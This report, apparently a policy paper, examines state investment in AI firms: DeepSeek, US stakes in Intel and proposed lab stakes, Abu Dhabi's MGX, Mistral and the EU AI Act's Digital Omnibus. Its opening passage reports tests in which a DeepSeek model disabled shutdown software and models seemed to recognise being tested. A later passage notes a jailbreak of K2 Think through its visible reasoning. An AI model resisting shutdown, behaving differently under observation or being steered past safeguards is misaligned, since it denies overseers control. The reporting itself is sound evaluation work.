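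AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports on tests that DeepSeek did not fund. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released on 17 October. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several evaluations, including blackmail scenarios. When warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, but this fell to 2 per cent when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Both groups found that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

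On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which it may withhold its most powerful models from public download. *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the policy has three levels of risk and four "red lines": cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (The News International, 2026) describes the policy as a plan to establish criteria, so its effect will depend on how DeepSeek applies them.

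The table sets these events beside the state's holding. The tests differ, so the results do not share a scale.

| Date | State-backed holding in DeepSeek | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | None | R1 complies with all 50 harmful requests |
| April 2026 | None | V4 Pro, the baseline for Concordia's comparison |
| August 2026 | About 0.3% | New V4 Pro substantially safer, but weak under attack |
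| October 2026 | About 5% once the second round closed | V4.1 Flash better on several tests; still resists shutdown |
| December 2026 | About 5% | Policy on withholding dangerous models |

The August model improved when the state owned almost none of the company, and DeepSeek had probably finished most of the work on V4.1 Flash before the larger state investment arrived in October. Only the December policy clearly came after that investment. State investment did not stop DeepSeek from taking more care, but the dates give little reason to think it was the cause.

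### Moonshot, other Chinese labs and American labs

To address the danger of cyberattacks, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, while the previous Kimi model had scored 33. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still much better at hacking than the previous one.

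This method suits an open-weight model better than guardrails do, because the missing knowledge stays missing when someone downloads the weights, although a skilled user could train some of it back in. Without that knowledge, the model is also less useful for defending computers. Moonshot accepted this drawback during intense competition, and its model still led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in early December.

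Other Chinese companies became more careful at about the same time. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model with evaluations by outside testers, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful new model closed. They started from a low base, as developers had published a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to an analysis that Thorbecke cites.

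The American laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI published formal safety policies in 2023, about three years before DeepSeek did. Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and DeepSeek an F in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index. The index gives credit for published policies and voluntary commitments, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage because they rely more on government rules. American models also did better on the jailbreak tests, which do not depend on policies or commitments.

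American laboratories also have more dangerous systems to control. Concordia found that DeepSeek's August model was less capable than the leading models in all five risk areas it tested. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, for example, but could not carry out a complete attack alone. Thorbecke notes that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly fear that their companies' unreleased models are too powerful to launch safely. If responsible development means safeguards that keep up with capability, an American company can have better safeguards than DeepSeek and still be further from meeting that standard.

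### Other possible causes of the change

Chinese companies with very different owners became more careful within a few months of each other. Tencent and Alibaba are publicly traded private-sector companies. Zhipu took money from several local state funds in 2025, and DeepSeek took most of its state money in October 2026. A shared cause is a more likely explanation for the companies' greater care than DeepSeek's change in ownership.

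Regulation may be one reason DeepSeek took more care. In September 2026 Beijing added loss of control to the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. The models had also become better at hacking and biology, which made an accident more likely and more embarrassing. DeepSeek was also preparing to sell shares to the public and would have wanted to avoid a scandal. State-backed investors may have privately asked for more care, but nobody has reported that they did.

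Competition could have either weakened or strengthened DeepSeek's safety efforts. Pressure to keep up may explain why the company released R1 with such weak safeguards, but a small staff or a lack of interest in safety could also explain it. By late 2026, however, a good safety report may have become a way to win cautious customers.

Evidence from one company is not enough to separate these causes. A better study would follow many Chinese laboratories, compare those that took state money with similar ones that did not, and give all their models the same safety tests before and after the investments. It would also need the investment contracts, because a state fund that can veto a release might affect safety differently from one without a vote. DeepSeek shows that a Chinese laboratory can take billions from state-backed investors without giving them control, and can improve its safeguards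 while competing hard, but a single case cannot show how often either happens.

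## The US government as an investor in AI companies

Unlike the Chinese state, which part-owns DeepSeek, the US government has no known stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other American frontier laboratory. But in August 2025 it bought almost 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and in 2026 President Trump began talking about taking shares in the laboratories too. Private investors pay for most American AI, but the government does a lot to make that investment cheaper and less risky, which American officials leave out when they contrast private innovation at home with state funding abroad.

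### Support without ownership

Public research money helped create the methods that AI companies use. For example, the National Science Foundation supported Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's work on reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards. Developers now use it to improve models' reasoning. This is the least selective kind of support, because researchers publish their results and any company, including a Chinese one, can use them.

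The Trump administration's first priority has been data centres. In *The Big AI State*, a January 2026 brief from the research institute Data & Society, Chen calls the administration's approach "derisking", which means making returns more certain so that private investors keep spending. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky, for AI data centres, and the White House told agencies to exempt more projects from environmental review. An executive order of July 2025 also promised loans, guarantees, grants and purchase agreements, though six months later officials had not given details. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture that Trump announced with OpenAI and its partners, involves no public funds.

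Tax rules may matter more. Since 2025, companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, a profitable company that spends $10 billion on servers can cut that year's tax bill by $2.1 billion instead of spreading the saving over several years. This is similar to an interest-free loan from the Treasury. Chen also cites an estimate that exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the government $19 billion in 2025, more than twice what it put into Intel. That exemption is less of a subsidy than it looks, because it only spares companies a tax that Trump had just introduced and that their foreign rivals do not pay.

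Defence contracts involve less money but give the government more leverage. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later wanted Anthropic to make its models available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on restricting their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Trump told every agency to stop using its products. That instruction was on hold in April while Anthropic fought the label in court. The government owned no shares in Anthropic, but it used its power as a customer to try to remove limits the company had set for itself.

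Anthropic also softened its core safety policy on 24 February 2026, the day it met with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. According to DW, the company wanted to remain competitive and blamed a policy environment that put competitiveness ahead of safety. A spokesperson said the change was unrelated to the Pentagon talks, and the shared date is not enough to show a connection.

The government also helps American companies sell abroad. Under another July 2025 order, the Commerce Department selects complete packages of American AI for special federal financing, such as loans from the Export-Import Bank. Officials can make this support depend on whether the buyer's country has "pro-innovation" regulation. Such a condition could encourage other governments to keep their AI rules light.

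### The Intel stake

The government became a shareholder in Intel by changing the terms of a grant. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised nearly $53 billion to revive American chipmaking, and the Biden administration awarded part of it to Intel. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at a below-market price of $20.47 each. Particle.news' *Trump Says He Should Have Sought a Bigger U.S. Stake in Intel* breaks the money down into $5.7 billion of CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion of other federal awards. The government had already committed this money to Intel, and the new agreement added only the shares.

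Intel was in a weak position to refuse because Trump had called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign two weeks earlier. WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* quotes Trump's account of their meeting, in which Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

The government has very few rights as a shareholder in Intel. In its announcement, Intel described the stake as passive. The government has no board seat or special access to information, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters. A five-year warrant lets it buy about 5 per cent more of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its contract chipmaking business. As part of the deal, Intel agreed to keep supplying the Pentagon, and the government gave up its right to reclaim, or share the profits from, $2.2 billion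 in grants it had already paid.

Quartz (2026) valued the government's stake in Intel at more than $50 billion in May 2026, over five times its cost. Trump thought the government could sell the shares gradually, according to Malay Mail (2026). The gain is unrealized until it does, and one company's recovery is weak evidence that officials choose investments well. The share price also doesn't show that public ownership improved Intel's chips, because demand for AI hardware was rising anyway.

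The administration has taken stakes in other companies, mostly to secure supplies that the United States might otherwise have to buy from China. The Pentagon paid $400 million for 15 per cent of MP Materials, the largest American producer of rare earths. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies $2.013 billion for quantum computing in exchange for shares, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* contrasts such deals with the rescues of banks and carmakers in 2008, which were meant to prevent an economic collapse.

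Some of these deals gave the government more control than the Intel one. MP Materials cannot buy back its own shares, which leaves it more money to invest. When the administration allowed Nippon Steel to take over U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. Chen sees little interest in Washington in using stakes to influence companies, but the U.S. Steel veto is an exception. The administration can negotiate for control when it cares about the result, so it chose the passive terms at Intel.

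### Proposals for a public stake in AI laboratories

The idea of federal stakes in AI laboratories came largely from OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested it to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and could pay the returns to households. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed a much larger version in early June.

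Trump took up the idea on 5 June, telling reporters that a partnership between AI companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that stakes of 1 to 5 per cent were under discussion, and that Trump and some industry leaders hoped a share of the profits would make AI more popular. Trump mentioned the American lead over China, but his main argument was about sharing wealth. The laboratories already had plenty of private money, so the proposal would have done little to help them overtake a rival.

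The details were vague. The companies' leaders learned of a meeting with Trump when he announced it, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. Semafor reported that his advisers disagreed about what to do with any shares. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

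On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation in March. Under the proposal, OpenAI and other large AI companies would donate similar stakes to a fund loosely modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

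Sanders wants AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in stock and the government to have seats on their boards. *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, a Reuters explainer in the Miami Herald, quotes him as saying that Americans "should be able to stop what's bad" as well as profit. It also describes a tax payable in stock, designed by two law professors, that would not give the government a controlling stake.

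The table compares the completed Intel deal with the two main proposals.

| | Intel deal, 2025 | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public share | 9.9% | 5% | 50% |
| How the government gets it | Exchanges grants for shares | Accepts a donation | Taxes companies in stock |
| Board seats | None | None reported | Yes |
| Condition on safety | None | None reported | None reported, but board seats would give influence |
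| Position in early December 2026 | Complete | No agreement announced | Needs a law from Congress |

Writing in The Wire China, Angela Zhang groups Anthropic with OpenAI as a company that has endorsed similar ideas, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, is more cautious. It lists sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing among the measures that might be needed if AI causes unprecedented unemployment. At about 5 per cent unemployment, it would expand citizens' existing capital accounts, which can currently hold index funds but not a stake in AI companies. Anthropic has also explored a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI industry, but none of these proposals offers shares to the government.

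Reports that Anthropic "denied" negotiating a stake are also thinly sourced. Freifeld and Alper of Reuters cited one unnamed source who said that the company and the administration had not discussed a stake. Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House and Commerce Department did not respond. A person familiar with the matter had told NOTUS much the same in June. Most likely, Anthropic supports sharing the gains from AI but was not negotiating a federal stake that summer.

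Trump had still not decided by the autumn. In an interview on 28 September he ruled out nationalising the laboratories, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He cited the profit on Intel, which suggests that one successful investment had made him keener on others. As of early December, neither the administration nor the two companies had announced a stake.

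Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November made a deal with the company harder. According to the Associated Press, its closing share price that day valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, so a 5 per cent stake would cost the government almost $88 billion. If the company instead donated new shares, it would dilute the stakes of everyone who had just bought in, and its directors would have to justify that to them.

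### How a stake could affect safety

A rough calculation gives the size of the conflict of interest that Zhang warned about. Suppose the government holds 5 per cent of a company worth $852 billion, and an order to delay a model lowers the company's value by a tenth. The government's stake would lose about $4.3 billion, which is small beside the federal budget. The government already depends on the profits of all companies because it taxes them, but a stake would give it a special interest in a few. A president who boasts about the value of those shares also has a political reason to protect it.

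Other industries provide some evidence for this conflict of interest. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned American facilities, such as power plants and water utilities. The public ones broke federal environmental law more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Governments owned those facilities outright, so the effect of a 5 per cent stake would probably be weaker. No comparable study exists for AI laboratories.

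The conflict could exist within a single department. Lutnick has negotiated federal stakes in several companies, and his department includes CAISI, which tests frontier models. In June 2026 Trump also put him in charge of export controls on Anthropic's newest models. If Lutnick managed a fund with shares in OpenAI but none in Anthropic, he would be deciding on restrictions for the main competitor of a company the fund had invested in, and even an honest decision would look suspect.

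A stake might also encourage a company to take more risk, because investors could assume that the government would rescue it. Zhang warns that public ownership could make AI companies "too big to fail". Lenders who expect a rescue charge less interest, so the company can borrow more for data centres than its prospects justify. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused controversy in 2025 when she suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance computing infrastructure. In November of that year, Altman said that OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip factories but had not pursued them for data centres.

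Investors can expect a government rescue even when the government owns no shares. Before 2008, they lent to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at low interest rates because they assumed the US government would rescue them, and it did. Investors could come to expect the same for a large AI company if it became important to the economy or the armed forces. A government stake would strengthen that expectation, though a small donated holding would probably do so less than a loan guarantee. The danger is mainly financial, but it becomes a safety problem if cheap funding lets a company build more powerful systems before it knows how to control them.

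As a shareholder with a seat on the board, however, the government would see internal test results before a launch and could argue for a delay. It could guarantee a delay only with a veto or an agreement that the company must pass certain tests first. An ordinary shareholding with 5 per cent of the votes is too small to overrule other investors.

The terms of a deal would therefore matter more than its size. A passive stake on Intel's terms gives the government a reason to want growth but no means of demanding care, which is the worst combination for safety. A golden share with no claim on profits would let the president block a dangerous release without giving the government a financial interest in a successful one. But such powers would improve safety only if the president wanted to use them. Trump opposes AI regulation, so board seats under his administration might do little for testing,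 though a later president could use them very differently.

One remedy for the conflict of interest is to separate the owner from the regulator. Norway's central bank manages its oil fund with some independence from the ministries that regulate industry. An American fund could also have independent managers who are barred from contact with CAISI. The managers could still vote for safety measures, but officials could no longer use the shares directly to enforce them, so the government would lose one possible benefit of public ownership.

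The government can also restrain an AI company without owning any of it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with a national security order, according to AFP's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* (2026). Officials were worried about inadequate safeguards, and they lifted the restrictions later that month. The episode weakens the argument that Washington needs shares to influence safety. But Semafor's reporter thought such controls could become a step towards a government stake. If an administration used a safety order to bargain for shares, companies would have good reason to distrust later safety orders.

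### Public shares or private capital

The best argument for a stake is that the public already carries some of the risk. Taxpayers fund research, give up revenue through tax breaks and may lend to energy projects, but Chen objects that they have no way to share the rewards. The Intel deal addressed this problem at one company, where the government received shares in return for money it would otherwise have given away. Supporters also point out that AI systems learn from material the public created. And if AI replaces much human work, income from capital may become the main way to share its benefits.

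The sums on offer are modest, however, compared with Trump's promise that the public would become "very rich". OpenAI's 5 per cent would be worth about $125 for each American, or $5 a year if the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value. Contributions from other companies would raise these amounts. Sanders's office thinks his fund could eventually reach $7 trillion, roughly $20,000 a person, but that estimate depends on AI companies becoming far more valuable and on a tax that Congress shows little sign of passing. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he did not expect normal dividends from these companies for a very long time. If he is right, a fund might have to sell shares to pay anyone.

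Opponents also worry about favouritism. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want a fund to protect them from regulation and competition. OpenAI's conduct gives this view some support, because Altman promoted public ownership while urging Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval for models. But he might sincerely favour both policies. The Next Web offers another explanation, that a gift of 5 per cent would be a hedge against having to give up something closer to Sanders's 50 per cent.

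A fund that held shares only in today's leaders would lose money whenever a start-up took their customers, so officials might favour the leaders in contracts or write rules that newcomers could not afford to follow. Waste is also a danger, as the corruption around China's Big Fund showed. Zuckerman adds that the United States runs a deficit and would have to borrow to finance a wealth fund. This is a good objection to buying shares at current prices, but not to accepting donated shares or a tax paid in stock.

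David Sacks would leave AI companies to private investors. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also warned against nationalisation. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his opposition to government shareholdings partly to libertarian beliefs and partly to concern about how Democrats might use the shares. Private investors risk their own money and can withdraw it from a failing company without weighing the political effect of job losses. Intel needed capital in 2025, but the leading AI laboratories can raise enough from private investors, as Anthropic did when it raised about $81 billion in its listing.

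The case for private capital is strong on speed but weaker on safety, because private shareholders also gain from an early launch and do not bear all the losses from an accident that harms other people. If the government owned no shares, regulators would not have a new reason to go easy on the companies, but that alone would not make anyone test a model. In its June proposals, Anthropic asked for independent evaluation of advanced models and for government authority to block dangerous deployments. Congress could grant that authority over every laboratory without buying shares in any of them.

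## State funding of AI in the United Arab Emirates and the European Union

The US government has only discussed owning shares in AI laboratories, but Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The European Union (EU) spends its public AI money mainly on computing centres in Europe, and France's public investment bank owns part of Mistral, the continent's best-known AI developer. Both the UAE and the EU want more AI capacity of their own and need American chips to get it.

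### Abu Dhabi's holdings in American laboratories

Abu Dhabi carries out much of its AI policy through two companies. G42, founded in 2018, builds data centres and models. MGX, founded in 2024, invests in AI companies and infrastructure. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) names G42 and the state-owned investor Mubadala as MGX's founding partners.

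MGX bought stakes in American laboratories five times in 2026. The private funding rounds in the table come from Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026).

| Month | Company | Total raised from all investors | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | $20 billion | Investor |
| February | Anthropic | $30 billion | Co-leader |
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion | Co-leader |
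| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | Investor |
| November | Anthropic's stock market listing | About $81 billion | Added to its stake |

The four private rounds raised $237 billion, more than half of the $416.6 billion that AI companies had raised in 2026 by the start of July. MGX supplied only part of the $237 billion. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares at the end of the first day of trading. That gain equals about 1.1 per cent of Anthropic's value that day, so MGX's whole stake must be larger than 1.1 per cent, though it is probably only a few per cent.

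Not all of this funding comes from the state. MGX closed its first fund in the summer of 2026 with $49 billion, and Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that the emirate turned to outside investors for the first time to raise it. In September, Abu Dhabi's financial centre announced that it had more than $100 billion in AI capital. *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (Dina, 2026) points out that one fund made up half of that total and that the announcement described the money both as spent and as held.

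MGX owns shares in three competing laboratories and profits whichever does best, so it has little reason to care which reaches a milestone first, but it does have a reason to want all of them to grow fast. Much of its other money also adds to American capacity. MGX and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX was also one of the first investors in Stargate. A UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies in the week of Anthropic's listing, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

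### American chips and their conditions

Abu Dhabi had to choose between American and Chinese technology. Its AI company G42 had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, and American officials feared that it would pass American technology on to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. It then sold its Chinese shares. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security.

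In May 2025 the Trump administration and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 is building a 1-gigawatt section, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to run. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres in the UAE. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

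Six months passed before the Commerce Department cleared the first large delivery to G42, up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent. That is about a third of G42's reported yearly share. The department required G42 to meet strict security and reporting rules, which are mainly meant to keep China from getting the chips. It announced no requirement for G42 to test models for dangerous abilities or withhold unsafe ones.

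American strategy may not be the only explanation for the deal. Also in May 2025, the Trump family's crypto company announced that MGX would use the company's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance. The New York Times investigated both deals and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly traded one for the other.

The arrangement makes it hard for the UAE to race the United States, because the US government can refuse the next licence and American companies would run most of the computing power in the UAE. The United States takes a different risk by placing a valuable part of its computing capacity in a monarchy whose interests could change.

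### Emirati models and G42's safety framework

The UAE also develops models. In September 2023 a government research centre, the Technology Innovation Institute, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. G42 and its partners released Jais, a model for Arabic and English, the same year. In September 2025 G42 and a state university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a small reasoning model. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen, so G42 was still using a Chinese model after giving up Chinese hardware. The university has since trained its own base model.

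None of these models reached the frontier, and there is no sign that any American laboratory worked faster because of them. In July 2026 G42 joined an alliance for open AI started by Nvidia. Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, quotes Peng Xiao's view that "frontier open models are essential". A small country has good reason to want open-weight models even if it cannot build the best one, because it can run them without a foreign company's permission.

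G42 published a Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, as it and 15 other companies had promised at the international AI summit in Seoul the year before. The framework starts with two dangers, automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each. G42 then chooses among four levels of protection against misuse and four levels of security against theft. If it cannot secure a model well enough, it must stop developing that model's capabilities. An internal board oversees the process.

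As written, this is stricter than anything attached to the American chips, but it has probably constrained G42 little. Under the framework, the company can presume that a model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant tests than an outside model that evaluators have already found to be below that threshold. Most Emirati models would pass this way. The framework also deals with extreme dangers rather than everyday ones. Within hours of K2 Think's release, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI got round its safeguards by reading the model's visible reasoning to learn why it had refused his requests.

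G42 made its promise in a diplomatic setting, as American and Chinese companies did, and competition did not stop it from doing so. The promise is not known to have been a condition of state funding. It would be seriously tested if G42 trained a model near the frontier on its new chips and found that its security was not good enough.

### Anthropic's decision to take Gulf money

Anthropic used to be wary of Gulf governments. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A Mubadala company did buy about $500 million of the shares. In July 2025 WIRED published a message from Dario Amodei telling staff that Anthropic would now seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's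 success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

Amodei thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He had hoped that no AI company would take the money, but once his competitors had, refusing it put Anthropic at a disadvantage. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because he did not want authoritarian governments to control part of the AI supply chain. He thought a small shareholding was less dangerous, but admitted that an investor who might fund the next round gains some soft power.

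Amodei explained the decision privately to his staff, which makes it unusually good evidence that competition changed a company's behaviour. But the pressure came from other American laboratories, not China. The decision also fits poorly with his proposal for a coalition of democracies that would lead in AI, since the UAE is a monarchy without competitive national elections. His defence was that a safety-minded company has little influence if it falls behind.

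Neither the message nor any other evidence so far shows that Gulf money made Anthropic less careful. According to Varghese, MGX said the $65 billion round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" as well as computing capacity. That statement describes a purpose but does not oblige Anthropic to spend a certain amount. Since the listing in November, Anthropic has lost much of its power to choose its shareholders, because anyone can buy its shares on the open market.

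### Europe's computing centres and Mistral

The EU wants to depend less on American technology. Its AI factories are public supercomputing centres that give start-ups, small companies and researchers free or cheap computing time. The EU had chosen 19 of these centres by October 2025, and it and its members have budgeted about €10 billion for the programme from 2021 to 2027.

The planned gigafactories are much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a €20 billion fund for four or five of them. The EU would pay at most 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, the participating countries would pay at least as much as the EU, and private investors would have to provide most of the rest. The fund is worth less than 4 per cent of the $650 billion that four American companies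 have said they will spend on AI in 2026. Most of the chips would probably come from Nvidia, so Europe's effort to become independent would also increase an American company's sales.

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, has a similar mix of backers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025 and received about 11 per cent of the company. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has invested since 2023. Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz are also shareholders. The French state has treated Mistral as a national champion, and the French armed forces are a customer, but private investors own most of the company.

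Abu Dhabi supports Mistral too. Varghese reports that MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral plan up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France through their Campus AI venture, about twice the 1.4 gigawatts they announced in May 2025. Mistral will have priority access. MGX is therefore helping a European competitor of the American laboratories in which it owns shares. This is more consistent with wanting a stake in every promising market than with joining the American side in a race.

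Mistral has influenced the EU's rules on AI. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. Supporters of this position mostly wanted European start-ups to be able to compete with American companies. The final law kept the duties but exempted open-weight models from some of them. Mistral later signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign.

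The argument from competitiveness extends beyond any one company. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in productivity because it created and expanded too few technology companies. He partly blamed heavy and inconsistent regulation. A year later he called for a pause in the next stage of the AI Act. Draghi was worried about decades of slow growth rather than who builds a decisive AI system first.

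### What changed in the AI Act

The AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for general-purpose models, and places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026.

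In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start when technical standards and other aids were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months. It also wanted governments, rather than companies, to be responsible for AI literacy, meaning that staff understand the systems they use. The proposals would also have spared companies from registering systems in sensitive fields if the companies judged them not to be high-risk.

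Lawmakers accepted the longest delay but rewrote much of the rest. They replaced the flexible start with fixed dates in 2027 and 2028, kept a simplified form of registration, and left the AI literacy duty with companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, describes the duty as softened because companies must now support AI literacy rather than ensure it. Lawmakers also narrowed the range of products covered. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

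Other changes made the law stricter. After a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's Grok, lawmakers banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. They also gave companies less time to add hidden marks to AI-made content than the Commission had proposed. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, gained the power to fine a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

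Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the amendments for a general pause, and most of the Act applies in December 2026. The table draws partly on Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

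| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No manipulative systems, social scoring or other prohibited uses | Applies since February 2025 |
| No systems for sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Support for AI literacy among staff | Applies in its softer form since July 2026 |
| Documents, copyright policy and training-data summary for general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; AI Office can enforce it since August 2026 |
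| Measures against cyberattacks, loss of control and similar risks for the most advanced models | Applies since August 2025; AI Office can enforce it since August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI; labelling deepfakes | Applies since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | Applies to new systems since August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
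| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The delay will have effects after 2027. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the lawmakers' reasons, a company can keep selling a high-risk system that does not meet the new requirements if it first sold that model before the deadline and does not change the design. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception. The postponement gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, though software that needs frequent updates may soon lose the exemption.

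### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

Officials gave several reasons for the law. In the recitals, lawmakers wrote that late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities had made the rules more expensive to follow than they had expected. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) gives the aim as preventing legal uncertainty. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister speaking for the Council, which represents the member governments, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in the Council's release of 29 June 2026. The European Commission (2025) had presented its proposals as part of a drive to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2029.

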